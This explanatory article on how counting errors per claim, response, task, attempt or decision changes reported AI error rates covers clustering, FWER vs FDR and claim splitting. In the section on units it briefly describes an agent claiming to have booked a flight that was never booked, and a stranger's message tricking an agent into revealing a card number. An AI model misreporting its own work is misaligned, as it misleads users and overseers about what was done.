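# How the choice of error unit changes conclusions about model reliability

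## What an error rate counts

An error rate is the number of errors a system makes divided by the number of chances it had to make one. Developers, auditors and regulators use error rates to describe how reliable artificial intelligence models are, including large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and agents (models that carry out work by operating other software). A model can get one date wrong in an otherwise sound answer, invent a whole answer, or book the wrong flight. Expressing such errors as a percentage requires choosing an error unit, which is the thing counted as right or wrong. It may be a single statement, a whole answer, a finished job, or a decision someone makes based on the answer. The same set of outputs can have an error rate of 5% with one unit and 100% with another.

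Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes a harm rate as a fraction whose numerator is the count of observed harms and whose denominator is the number of opportunities for them. The numerator can't be interpreted alone. If reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems. For self-driving cars, the obvious denominator is miles driven. Hospitals have at least three candidates: every model output, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. The choice matters because a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs. A hypothetical hospital with 10 harmed patients, 1,000 encounters, 4,000 AI-assisted decisions and 200,000 model outputs has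 a harm rate of 1% per encounter, 0.25% per decision and 0.005% per output.

### Errors, graders and samples

An error rate depends on what counts as an error as well as on the denominator. Suppose a user asks who heads an institution, and the model gives the right name with an invented appointment date. FreshQA, a test of questions about current facts, has two scoring rules for such cases. The strict rule checks every assertion, while the relaxed rule credits a correct main answer if the other details do not contradict it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of methods for reducing false output, reports the effect of adding search results to the prompts of GPT-4, an early OpenAI model. Accuracy rose by 47.0 percentage points under the strict rule and by 31.4 under the relaxed one.

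Some claims can't be verified, and the error rate depends on how a study counts them. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a study of models that pass answers to one another, reports 85,022 claims, of which 77,293 were supported, 5,540 were hallucinated (fabricated or false) and 2,189 were unverifiable. The hallucinated claims make up 6.5% of all claims and 6.7% of those that could be verified or refuted. Counting the unverifiable claims as errors too raises the rate to 9.1%. *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (2026), which tests models on price charts, counts a response as free of hallucination when the evidence is ambiguous. It also leaves out calculation mistakes and claims that the model retracts before its conclusion.

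The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an error occurred, and changing the grader can change an error rate as much as changing the unit. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer 300 questions and labelled each of the 900 answers as a whole by hand. They called an answer wrong if at least one claim in it contradicted the reference answer or was a false specific, such as a wrong name or date. By that standard, one of the models, Mistral-7B, got 51.0% of its answers wrong. They then had other models grade the same answers, again as wholes. Under an instruction to treat anything the short reference answer did not support as a hallucination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked 99% of Mistral's answers wrong. Under an instruction that matched the human standard, it marked 59% wrong. Anthropic's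 Claude Opus 4.7 marked only 54% wrong even under the harsher instruction, so the wording alone does not explain GPT-5.4's 99%.

Comparing two models, or two error units, is useful only if the grader stays the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators use the same graders and scoring criteria for every model they compare. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

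The last choice is where the sample comes from. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of test items from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A single accuracy figure might refer to either, and actual use may differ from both. Reliability engineers describe use with an operational profile, which records how often each kind of demand occurs in practice. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, the error rate would be about 13%, compared with about 41% if the proportions were reversed.

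An operational profile gives proportions but not volume. The volume, called exposure, is the number of claims, tasks, requests or hours a deployment will involve. A service that writes 1,000 responses a day, each with ten claims, has an exposure of 10,000 claims a day. At an error rate of 5% per claim, it produces 500 wrong claims a day.

### The units

Six error units are common in evaluations. Planning a trip to Lisbon with an AI agent can illustrate each of them.

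- A claim is a statement extracted from a response that a grader can check on its own, such as "the museum closes on Mondays".
- A response is one complete answer by the model to one prompt: the half page it writes when the traveller asks what to see on a Monday.
- A step is one action or tool call within an agent's work on a task, such as a single search of an airline's website.
- A task is a bounded piece of work with a success criterion, which may take many steps or responses. "Book a return flight for under 200 euros" is a task.
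- An attempt is one run at a task, or one try by an attacker. If the agent fails to find a fare and starts the booking afresh, that is a second attempt. A single message from a stranger who wants to trick the agent into revealing the traveller's card number is also an attempt.
- A decision is a choice that has consequences, made by a model or by someone relying on it. The traveller makes one on reading about the museum and going on Tuesday instead.

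Larger units, such as a conversation or a user, are made up of several of these. Terms also vary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for example, uses "trial" for what others call an attempt. It also separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent may end its run by writing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A run can also be scored as a failure even though it served the user well. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution.

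### One log on every unit

Suppose an assistant completes five tasks. Each task takes two responses and each response contains ten claims, for 100 claims in all. A grader checks every claim and finds five wrong. A response counts as wrong if it contains at least one wrong claim, and a task counts as wrong if either of its responses does.

| Error unit | Number in the log | Error rate if all five errors fall in one response | Error rate if each task has one error |
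|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 100 | 5% | 5% |
| Response | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Task | 5 | 20% | 100% |
| Decision based on one random claim per task | 5 | 5% | 5% |

The claim-level error rate does not depend on where the errors fall, but the response-level and task-level rates depend heavily on it. Statisticians call the tendency of errors to fall together clustering. For a fixed number of wrong claims, more clustering means fewer spoiled responses and tasks.

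The bottom two rows are consistent, though they may look odd together. When the errors are spread out, every task contains a mistake, but a reader who relies on one randomly chosen claim from each task is misled only 5% of the time, because one of the 20 claims in each task is wrong. The 100% figure matters to someone who must approve the whole of each task, and the 5% figure matters to someone who looks up a single fact. When all the errors are in one response, the reader's average risk is still 5%, but it is 25% on that task and zero on the other four.

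The responses in the same log could also be steps or attempts. If each response is a step in an agent's work, the step-level error rate equals the response-level rate, 10% or 50%. If the two responses are instead separate attempts at the same task, and the errors are spread out, every task has one attempt with an error and one without. A user who can recognise and keep the error-free attempt succeeds on all five tasks, while a user who needs both attempts to be error-free succeeds on none. The task-level error rate is therefore 0% or 100%, depending on a rule about attempts that is unrelated to the model.

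### Averages and totals

Every response in that log has ten claims. Real responses vary in length, so the pooled average and the per-response average can differ. Suppose a short response has two claims, one of them wrong, and a long response has 18 claims, all correct. The pooled average counts all claims together, so one wrong claim out of 20 gives 5%. The per-response average is the mean of the two responses' error rates, 50% and 0%, which is 25%. If the single error were in the long response instead, the pooled average would still be 5%, but the per-response average would be 2.8%.

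The pooled average and the per-response average are both valid error rates. The pooled average is the chance that a claim picked at random from all responses is wrong, so long responses weigh more. The per-response average is the chance of an error when one picks a response at random and then a claim within it, so all responses weigh the same whatever their length. Published papers use both, often under the same name. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports pooled counts, while *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) calculates the share of wrong claims in each written rationale and averages it across rationales.

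The per-response average also differs from the response-level error rate, which counts a response once however many errors it contains. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test of factual claims, 60.4% of responses contained at least one false claim, and on average 49.8% of the claims in those responses were false. The other responses contained no false claims, so the per-response average over all responses is about 30%, half the response-level rate.

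Behind these variants lie three quantities that people loosely call "the error rate":

- the share of units in error, such as 5% of claims;
- the probability of at least one error in some larger bundle, such as a task;
- the expected number of errors in that bundle.

In the 100-claim log, the expected number of errors is one per task however the errors are spread across tasks, but the probability that a task has at least one error is 20% or 100% depending on that spread. An expected number, unlike a probability, can exceed one. For example, a 40-claim response with a 5% error rate per claim contains two errors on average. An editor staffing a corrections desk needs the expected number, while a lawyer who must withdraw a filing over a single false citation needs the probability of at least one error. Converting between them requires information about how errors cluster, as the formulas in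 the next section show.

### Failure on demand and failure per hour

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, classifies safety functions by how they operate. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces an explanation from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives examples. A chemical plant's protection system and a car's anti-lock brakes act only when needed, while a furnace's burner control and an aircraft's fly-by-wire controls work all the time.

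A broken emergency shutdown valve does no harm until it is needed. For a function that is seldom needed, engineers therefore measure the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed. A broken burner control can cause an accident at once, so the useful measure is its number of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* assigns the first measure to an emergency shutdown and the second to the control of a railway switch. The hourly measure used to be called a probability. IEC's *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour* (2025), a dictionary entry, notes that the current standard for machinery now uses "frequency" instead. The difference between the probability and the frequency of failure is the same as the difference between the chance of an error and the expected number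 of errors.

Some language models act only on request, and others run continuously. A chatbot that answers when asked is like the shutdown valve, while an agent that monitors a server all night is closer to the burner control. Zhao accordingly lists failures per task or conversation as possible measures for a language-model service, along with events per response or per hour.

The standards grade safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the strictest. Level 2 requires either a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, or a failure frequency between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million per hour. The ranges differ by a factor of 10,000, mostly because a year has 8,760 hours, so they describe nearly the same risk for a function that faces one demand a year.

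At other demand rates, the per-demand and hourly scales give different levels. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, consider a valve that must open when pressure builds up in a gas-flaring system, with a mechanical device as backup. They hold the tolerable frequency of accidents fixed and vary only how often the pressure rises. At two demands a year, the valve is allowed to fail on 1 demand in 200, which is level 2. At 20 demands a year, it is allowed to fail on only 1 in 2,000, which is level 3. In both cases the valve is allowed to fail to respond once in 100 years, or about 1.1 times per million hours, which is level 1 on the hourly scale.

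## Converting a rate from one unit to another

Both versions of the 100-claim log had a claim-level error rate of 5%, but 10% of the responses had an error in one version and 50% in the other. Converting a claim-level rate to a response-level rate requires knowing how many claims a response contains and how strongly the errors cluster. The claims are easy to count, but clustering is harder to measure. Even when clustering is unknown, the claim-level rate limits how high or low the response-level rate can be.

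### Limits without assumptions

If p is the claim-level error rate and each response contains n claims, the average number of errors per response is np, regardless of how the errors are distributed among responses. With p = 5% and n = 10, the average is 0.5 errors per response.

If each response contains n claims and a share p of all claims are wrong, the share of responses with at least one error can range from p to np, or to 100% if np exceeds 1. It equals p when every claim in each faulty response is wrong, and np when each faulty response has exactly one error. With ten claims per response and 5% of claims wrong, between 5% and 50% of responses contain an error.

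These limits are often too wide to be useful. A model with p = 1% that writes 100 claims per response could have errors in anywhere from 1% to 100% of its responses. In the other direction, if 30% of ten-claim responses contain an error, the claim-level rate could be anywhere from 3% to 30%.

The exact response-level rate is np, the average number of errors per response, divided by the average number of errors in a faulty response. If responses average half an error each and the faulty ones average two, then 25% of responses are faulty. This equation always holds, but it doesn't save any counting, because anyone who can count the errors in the faulty responses can also count the faulty responses. It is useful for showing that a model can lower its response-level rate either by making fewer errors or by making the same number in fewer responses.

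### The independence formula

The usual shortcut is to assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim doesn't change the chance that the others are wrong. Each claim is right with probability 1 − p, so all n are right with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a claim-level error rate of 1%, the formula and the limits give the following response-level rates.

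| Claims per response | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

For small p, the share of responses with at least one error depends almost entirely on np, the average number of errors per response. About 39% of responses contain an error whether they have 50 claims with a 1% error rate or 100 claims with a 0.5% error rate. When np is below about 0.1, the share is close to np. Above that, it grows more slowly than np because more of the errors occur in responses that already have one. Even with an average of one error per response, about 37% of responses have none.

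The formula also converts a target error rate for responses into one for claims. If at most 5% of 50-claim responses may contain an error, at most about one claim in a thousand can be wrong.

### Clustering

Errors in the same response often share a cause. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of answers to scholarly questions, describes a system that was asked about "BVI noise", expanded the acronym as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and then discussed the wrong physics. A model that knows little about a person is also likely to get several facts about that person wrong.

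The beta-binomial model is a standard way to allow for this. It assigns each response its own error rate at random, and each claim in the response is then wrong with that probability, independently of the rest. The error rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with the overall rate p as its mean. A wider spread of error rates means a higher within-response correlation, ρ. This correlation ranges from 0, where every response has the same error rate and the independence formula holds, to 1, where each response is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

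If p = 5%, n = 10 and ρ = 0.2, one wrong claim raises the chance that any other given claim in the response is wrong from 5% to 24%. Each correct claim makes the next more likely to be correct, because it raises the chance that the response is one of the better ones. The first claim has a 95% chance of being right, the second has a 96% chance if the first is right, and the third has a 96.7% chance if both are right. Multiplying the ten probabilities in this sequence gives a 76% chance of no errors. About 24% of responses therefore contain an error, compared with 40% under independence. (This figure matches the earlier 24% only by coincidence.) The average is still half an error per response, but a response with any errors now has 2.1 on average instead of 1.2.

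For other values, the beta distribution has parameters α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, which are 0.2 and 3.8 in this example. The chance of no errors is the product of (β + i)/(α + β + i) for i from 0 to n − 1. With p fixed at 5%, the share of responses with an error is as follows.

| Correlation ρ | 10 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 23% |
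| 1 | 5% | 5% |

The correlation matters most for long responses. If errors are independent, each added claim cuts the chance of an error-free response by the same factor, so the chance falls exponentially with the number of claims, n. Under the beta-binomial model, it falls much more slowly, as a power of n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the same power law for repeated attempts at test problems, using the same algebra, although the event of interest there is at least one success among many attempts.

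The independence formula gives an upper limit on the share of responses containing an error whenever responses differ in their error rates and claims are otherwise independent, whatever the distribution of those rates. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the equivalent result for successes among attempts. For example, if half of all responses have an error rate of zero and half have a rate of 10%, the average is 5%. Ten-claim responses in the error-prone half contain an error 65% of the time, so the overall share is 33%. Putting the average rate of 5% into the formula gives 40%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which predicts the results of repeated sampling, includes the same caution about putting an average success rate into the formula.

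Variation inside a response has the opposite effect. Suppose the first five claims of every response are always right and the last five are each wrong 10% of the time. The average is still 5%, but 41% of responses now contain an error, slightly more than the formula's 40%. Real responses may look a little like this. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier findings that false claims often become more common towards the end of a response. The effect is small in this example, though, and differences between responses usually matter more.

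Measured correlations vary widely. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short answers against ten-item checklists. It misgraded 4.72% of the items on the 180 answers with usable verdicts, and the correlation between errors on the same answer was 0.063. Under the beta-binomial model, about 31% of checklists would contain at least one grading error, compared with 38% if errors were independent. Although these are a grader's errors rather than a writer's, they show that even a weak correlation visibly changes the share of checklists with an error.

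Bay and Yearick found much larger correlations. They analysed logs in which two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each of many mathematics problems. The correlation between attempts at the same problem ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. In a separate log from a smaller model, nearly all the correlation came from some problems being harder than others. After controlling for the problem, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007.

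Unlike in separate attempts, a model writes each claim in a response after the earlier ones, so it could build on its own mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using biographies written by GPT-4o. After a wrong fact, the next fact was slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect disappeared a fact or two later. They also put a false statement, such as a wrong date of birth, in the first sentence and had the model continue. The later sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence.

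Long chains of errors, like the one that began with "BVI", were therefore not typical of these biographies. This doesn't show that the errors were independent, because Zhao and colleagues measured the correlation around each response's own error rate, which removes the differences between responses that the beta-binomial model describes. If GPT-4o got 2% of the facts about famous people wrong and 30% of the facts about obscure people, errors would cluster in the biographies of obscure people even if no error led to another.

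Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance would predict. Suppose every response from a model contains ten claims, of which exactly one is an invented reference and the rest are correct. The claim-level error rate is 10%, so the independence formula predicts errors in 65% of responses, but the actual figure is 100%. The beta-binomial model can't represent this case because it doesn't allow errors within a response to be negatively correlated.

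### When two models change places

A model with a lower claim-level error rate than another can have a higher response-level rate if it makes more claims per response. Suppose model A gets 2% of its claims wrong and makes 20 claims per response, while model B gets 3% wrong and makes eight. If errors are independent, 33% of A's responses contain at least one error, compared with 22% of B's.

When error rates are low, such a reversal occurs roughly when the model with the higher p has the lower np. Here np is 0.4 for A and 0.24 for B. A's claim-level rate is two thirds of B's, so A can write up to one and a half times as many claims per response, about 12, before its response-level rate exceeds B's. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports a real case among systems that answer questions about EU data protection law. One system had a smaller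 share of unsupported claims than another (2.9% against 4.7%) but a larger share of answers with at least one (30.9% against 21.5%), because its answers were more than twice as long.

Clustering of errors within responses can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both write ten claims per response. One gets 4% of its claims wrong, with independent errors, and the other gets 5% wrong, with a within-response correlation of 0.2. The first has errors in 34% of its responses and the second in only 24%. If a model writes n claims per response and gets a fraction p of them wrong, its share of responses with errors is np divided by the average number of errors in a faulty response. The ranking reverses exactly when this share is lower for the model with the higher p.

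B is the safer choice for a user who needs only eight claims, but not for everyone who cares about whole responses. A's responses are longer and contain more correct information, about 19.6 true claims on average against B's 7.8. A user who needs 20 claims can get them from one response by A, with a 33% chance of at least one error. Getting 20 claims from B takes two and a half responses, with a 46% chance of at least one error. For that user, B's lower error rate per response comes mostly from leaving out the other 12 claims.

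### Responses of different lengths

In the examples so far, each model's responses have all been the same length. In practice lengths vary, and putting the average length into the independence formula gives the wrong answer even if every claim is equally likely to be wrong. Take p = 5%, with half the responses containing two claims and half containing 38. The average is 20 claims, for which the formula gives 64%. In fact, 10% of the short responses and 86% of the long ones contain an error, or 48% overall. The actual share is lower because the errors are concentrated in the long responses, and a response with several errors is counted only once.

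The error rate may also change with response length. The table below keeps the same mix of two-claim and 38-claim responses and the same pooled average of 5%, but varies how the errors are divided between the two groups. Within each group, errors are independent.

| Claims wrong in short responses | Claims wrong in long responses | Per-response average | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
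| 0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 44% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 48% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 26% | 69% |

A pooled average of 5% can therefore correspond to very different response-level rates, even when the response lengths are known. The response-level rate is higher when more of the errors fall in short responses, because a short response has little room for more than one error.

Evidence suggests that in factual writing, longer responses have higher error rates. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 5.5% of the facts were wrong, compared with 9.5% in biographies of about 500 words. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a biography five times as long has nearly nine times as many errors. In descriptions of other subjects, such as a virus, the rise was smaller, from 1.9% to 3.1%. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to the model running out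 of reliable knowledge, because accuracy fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several.

It is risky to apply a claim-level rate measured on short answers to long reports, because a longer text has more claims and each may be less reliable. It is safer to measure the response-level rate directly, at the lengths users will see.

### How large an improvement looks

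Suppose the old version of a model gets 10% of its claims wrong, the new version gets 5% wrong, and both write 20 claims per response. If the errors are independent, one can describe the improvement in several ways.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are wrong | 10% | 5% | halved |
| Errors per response | 2 | 1 | halved |
| Responses with an error | 88% | 64% | down by about a quarter |
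| Responses without an error | 12% | 36% | almost tripled |

All four rows describe the same improvement. The response-level rate falls by less because many of the old responses had two or more errors, and removing one of them doesn't make a response error-free. To halve the response-level rate, from 88% to 44%, the new version would need a claim-level rate of about 2.9%, a cut of more than 70%.

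At low error rates, the relative improvement is nearly the same per claim and per response. In 20-claim responses, halving the per-claim error rate p from 0.1% to 0.05% also halves the share of faulty responses, from about 2% to 1%, because hardly any faulty responses had more than one error. A developer whose model is very accurate can therefore quote the relative improvement in either unit. If a model makes several errors per response, a large drop in p may barely reduce the share of faulty responses until most of the errors are gone.

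The effect on each rate also depends on which errors a change removes. Suppose a model writes 100 responses of 20 claims each. Five responses have ten errors each, another 50 have one each, and the rest have none. These 100 errors give a claim-level rate of 5% and a response-level rate of 55%. One fix removes all the errors in the five worst responses, perhaps by making the model look up subjects it knows little about. Another removes the 50 isolated errors. Both cut the claim-level rate to 2.5%, but the first leaves errors in 50% of responses and the second in only 5%, so the second looks far better by the response-level rate. A user who would notice one wrong date but be badly misled by a response with ten errors might well prefer the first.

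### Family-wise error rate and false discovery rate

Statisticians have long debated a similar choice. A medical researcher who compares two treatments on 15 outcomes runs 15 tests, and some differences can look significant by chance. The traditional safeguard is to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding in the set. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed instead limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, with the share set at zero when there are no findings.

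If each claim a model makes counts as a finding, the response-level error rate corresponds to the family-wise error rate, and the per-response average corresponds to the false discovery rate. The pooled average corresponds to the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings. Benjamini and Hochberg considered this ratio but decided against it for their purpose because, when there is no real effect to find, every finding is false and the ratio is 100% however cautious the researcher is.

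The false discovery rate is never higher than the family-wise error rate. Applied to responses, this means the average share of wrong claims per response is never higher than the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. A faulty response counts fully toward the response-level rate, but only its share of wrong claims counts toward the per-response average. The two are equal only if every claim in every faulty response is wrong.

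Choosing between the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate can change a scientific conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial's investigators had concluded that one treatment substantially lowered deaths in hospital, based on a p-value of 0.0095 (the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatments were equally good). Mortality was one of 15 comparisons. The simplest way to keep the family-wise error rate at 5% is to divide 5% by 15 and accept only p-values below 0.0033, because the chance of at least one false positive is at most 15 times the chance in each comparison. Three findings on allergic reactions and bleeding pass this test, but the mortality finding doesn't. If the false discovery rate is held at 5% instead, the mortality finding passes too.

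Limiting the family-wise error rate protects against any error in the set, which matters when one error is enough to spoil the result. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of comparing several new treatments with a standard one, where doctors will adopt only one of those that appear better. Dosage instructions are similar, since a patient may follow every line. Limiting the false discovery rate protects against a result made up largely of errors. This suits the screening of chemicals for possible drugs, where a few false leads waste some laboratory time but too many would overwhelm the next stage. It also suits a reader who uses a model's response as a list of leads to check.

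Earlier methods for filtering a language model's claims removed those in which the model had least confidence until the chance that at least one remaining claim was false fell below a chosen limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the expected share of remaining claims that are false. This share is harder to guarantee mathematically because a stricter filter can raise it, whereas removing more claims never raises the chance that a false one remains. Suppose a response has ten claims, and the only false one is the claim the model is most sure of. A filter that keeps the two most confident claims raises the false share from 10% to 50%. In tests on medical answers, the paper's method kept the false share at its target and retained more true claims than the alternatives tried.

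Each rate leaves out something that can matter, so neither is the single right choice. A false discovery rate of 5% is an average, so one response in 20 could be entirely wrong. A response with one wrong claim adds as much to the family-wise error rate as a response with ten, and a filter that keeps this rate low may have to discard many true claims, especially from long responses.

The family-wise error rate also depends on which claims are grouped into a family. If 0.1% of claims are wrong, independently of one another, then about 1% of ten-claim responses and about 10% of conversations with ten such responses contain at least one error. A service that produces 10,000 claims a day will make at least one error practically every day. The expected share of false claims is 0.1% in all three cases.

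## Errors per claim

The share of false claims depends on what an evaluator counts as a claim, but not on how the evaluator groups the claims. A sentence can contain several checkable facts or none, so someone has to extract them before counting errors. Most methods work in five steps.

1. Split the response into short statements that each make sense alone.
2. Discard what nobody can check, such as advice, opinions and metaphors.
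3. Retrieve evidence for each remaining claim from an encyclopaedia, a search engine or a given document.
4. Grade each claim against the evidence.
5. Average the verdicts, either within each response first or over all claims at once.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to biographies of 183 people written by three AI systems. Human annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. A system's score is the mean over its biographies, leaving out the people it declined to write about. ChatGPT wrote about 35 facts per biography and scored 58.3%, so on average 41.7% of the facts in a biography counted as errors. PerplexityAI, which searches the web, scored 71.5%.

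The error rate can change a great deal depending on how irrelevant statements are counted. The annotators marked about 16% of PerplexityAI's facts as irrelevant, often because the system had copied unrelated search results. These facts counted as errors. Excluding them would have lowered PerplexityAI's error rate from 28.5% to about 15%.

Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version. One language model splits the text into facts, and another uses passages retrieved from Wikipedia to grade each one.

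### Precision, recall and F1@K

Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise its precision by writing less and including only the claims it is most likely to get right. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced a test that also penalises short answers. LongFact is a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that ask for long, factual responses, and SAFE is the automated grader that goes with it. As Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe it, SAFE extracts claims, rewrites vague references, drops claims it considers irrelevant and checks the rest with Google Search. The final score, F1@K, combines precision with recall, which here means how close the response comes to a target number of supported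 claims, K. If a response has C claims and the evidence supports S of them, then:

- precision P = S/C;
- recall R = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K;
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0.

Suppose K is 20. A response with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 25%, so its F1@K is 0.40. A response with 25 claims, of which 20 are supported, has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%, so its F1@K is 0.89. If K were 5, the short response would score 1.00 and the long one would still score 0.89.

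The choice of K can therefore decide which model wins, and no value is obviously right. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the responses of the models they tested, so adding a few models that make many claims can change every model's score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead.

F1@K also gives credit for any supported claim, even one the question didn't call for. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) instead compile a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents and check how many the response covers. On LongFact prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per response and covered 44.4% of the listed facts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made about 38 claims and covered 42.6%. Most of Gemini's extra claims covered no additional facts on the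 list.

### One sentence, two claims or six

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the instructions OpenAI gives its automated grader. They contain a two-sentence description of Barack Obama that yields six claims, one of which is that he was president from 2009 to 2017. If the description had those years wrong, the error rate would be 1 in 6, or 17%. If each sentence counted as one claim, the rate would be 1 in 2, or 50%.

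Splitting a statement into smaller claims usually lowers the error rate when the mistake is in a detail, but much less when the mistake is in something the other claims share. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Counted as a single claim, the statement would have an error rate of 100% whether only the last part were false or the house weren't a museum at all. Counted as four claims, it would have an error rate of 25% in the first case and 75% in the second.

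People and models don't always split text into claims the same way. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT usually extracted more. *MedScore* (2025) tried three splitting methods on medical answers. FActScore's method produced the most claims, but a manual check of three responses found 81.3% of its claims invalid. The method was designed for biographies, and medical advice contains many conditions that are easy to lose in splitting.

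Splitting can also go well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 extracted claims and found that only one misrepresented the response, although another 13 made no sense without their context. A faithful list of claims can still be too fine or too coarse. All four Longwood House claims follow from the original statement.

One remedy is to keep a fact together with its qualifications. Song and colleagues define a claim as a single event or state with all the details needed to identify it, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one claim. Annotators preferred these claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. *TriQua* (2026) also counts a basic fact and its qualifiers as one claim. The drawback is that a wrong year then counts as much as a wrong founder.

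How a response is split also affects how accurately a grader judges it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that graders tend to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of those parts. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting claims, although splitting should help with this problem, and it cost two to four times as much.

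*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, splitting claims into parts improved the grading when each part came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every part came with the same evidence. On another dataset, without evidence for each part, splitting made the grading worse. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the best size for a claim depends on the grader. Claim-level error rates are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same splitter and grader. But according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the procedure for splitting and checking is "always underspecified".

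### One mistake, six false claims

Suppose a ten-claim biography puts a scientist's laboratory in Leiden when it was in Utrecht. Everything else in the biography is correct, including five other claims about the laboratory, such as when it opened and how many people worked there. If the splitter adds the city to each of those five claims so that they can be understood alone, as in "the laboratory in Leiden opened in 1962", all six claims about the laboratory are false and the error rate is 60%. If the splitter writes "her laboratory opened in 1962" and leaves the city out of the other four as well, only the claim about the city is false and the rate is 10%.

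The 10% figure is more useful to a developer who wants to count the model's separate mistakes, while the 60% figure better reflects the experience of a reader who looks up one fact about the laboratory and goes to the wrong city's archive. FActScore's annotators could label a fact irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported one. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so this label lowers the score as much as labeling them unsupported would.

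Repetition raises a similar problem. If a response makes ten different claims, one of them false, and repeats the false one twice, the error rate is 25% (3 of 12) when every statement counts and 10% (1 of 10) when each distinct claim counts once. OpenAI tells its grader to list a repeated claim only once, and *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* also removes near-duplicates.

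### Adding easy claims

Suppose a response makes ten claims and two are wrong, so its error rate is 20%. If the model then adds ten easy true claims, such as that Paris is in France, the error rate falls to 10%. The two false claims remain, and anyone who relies on them is no better off.

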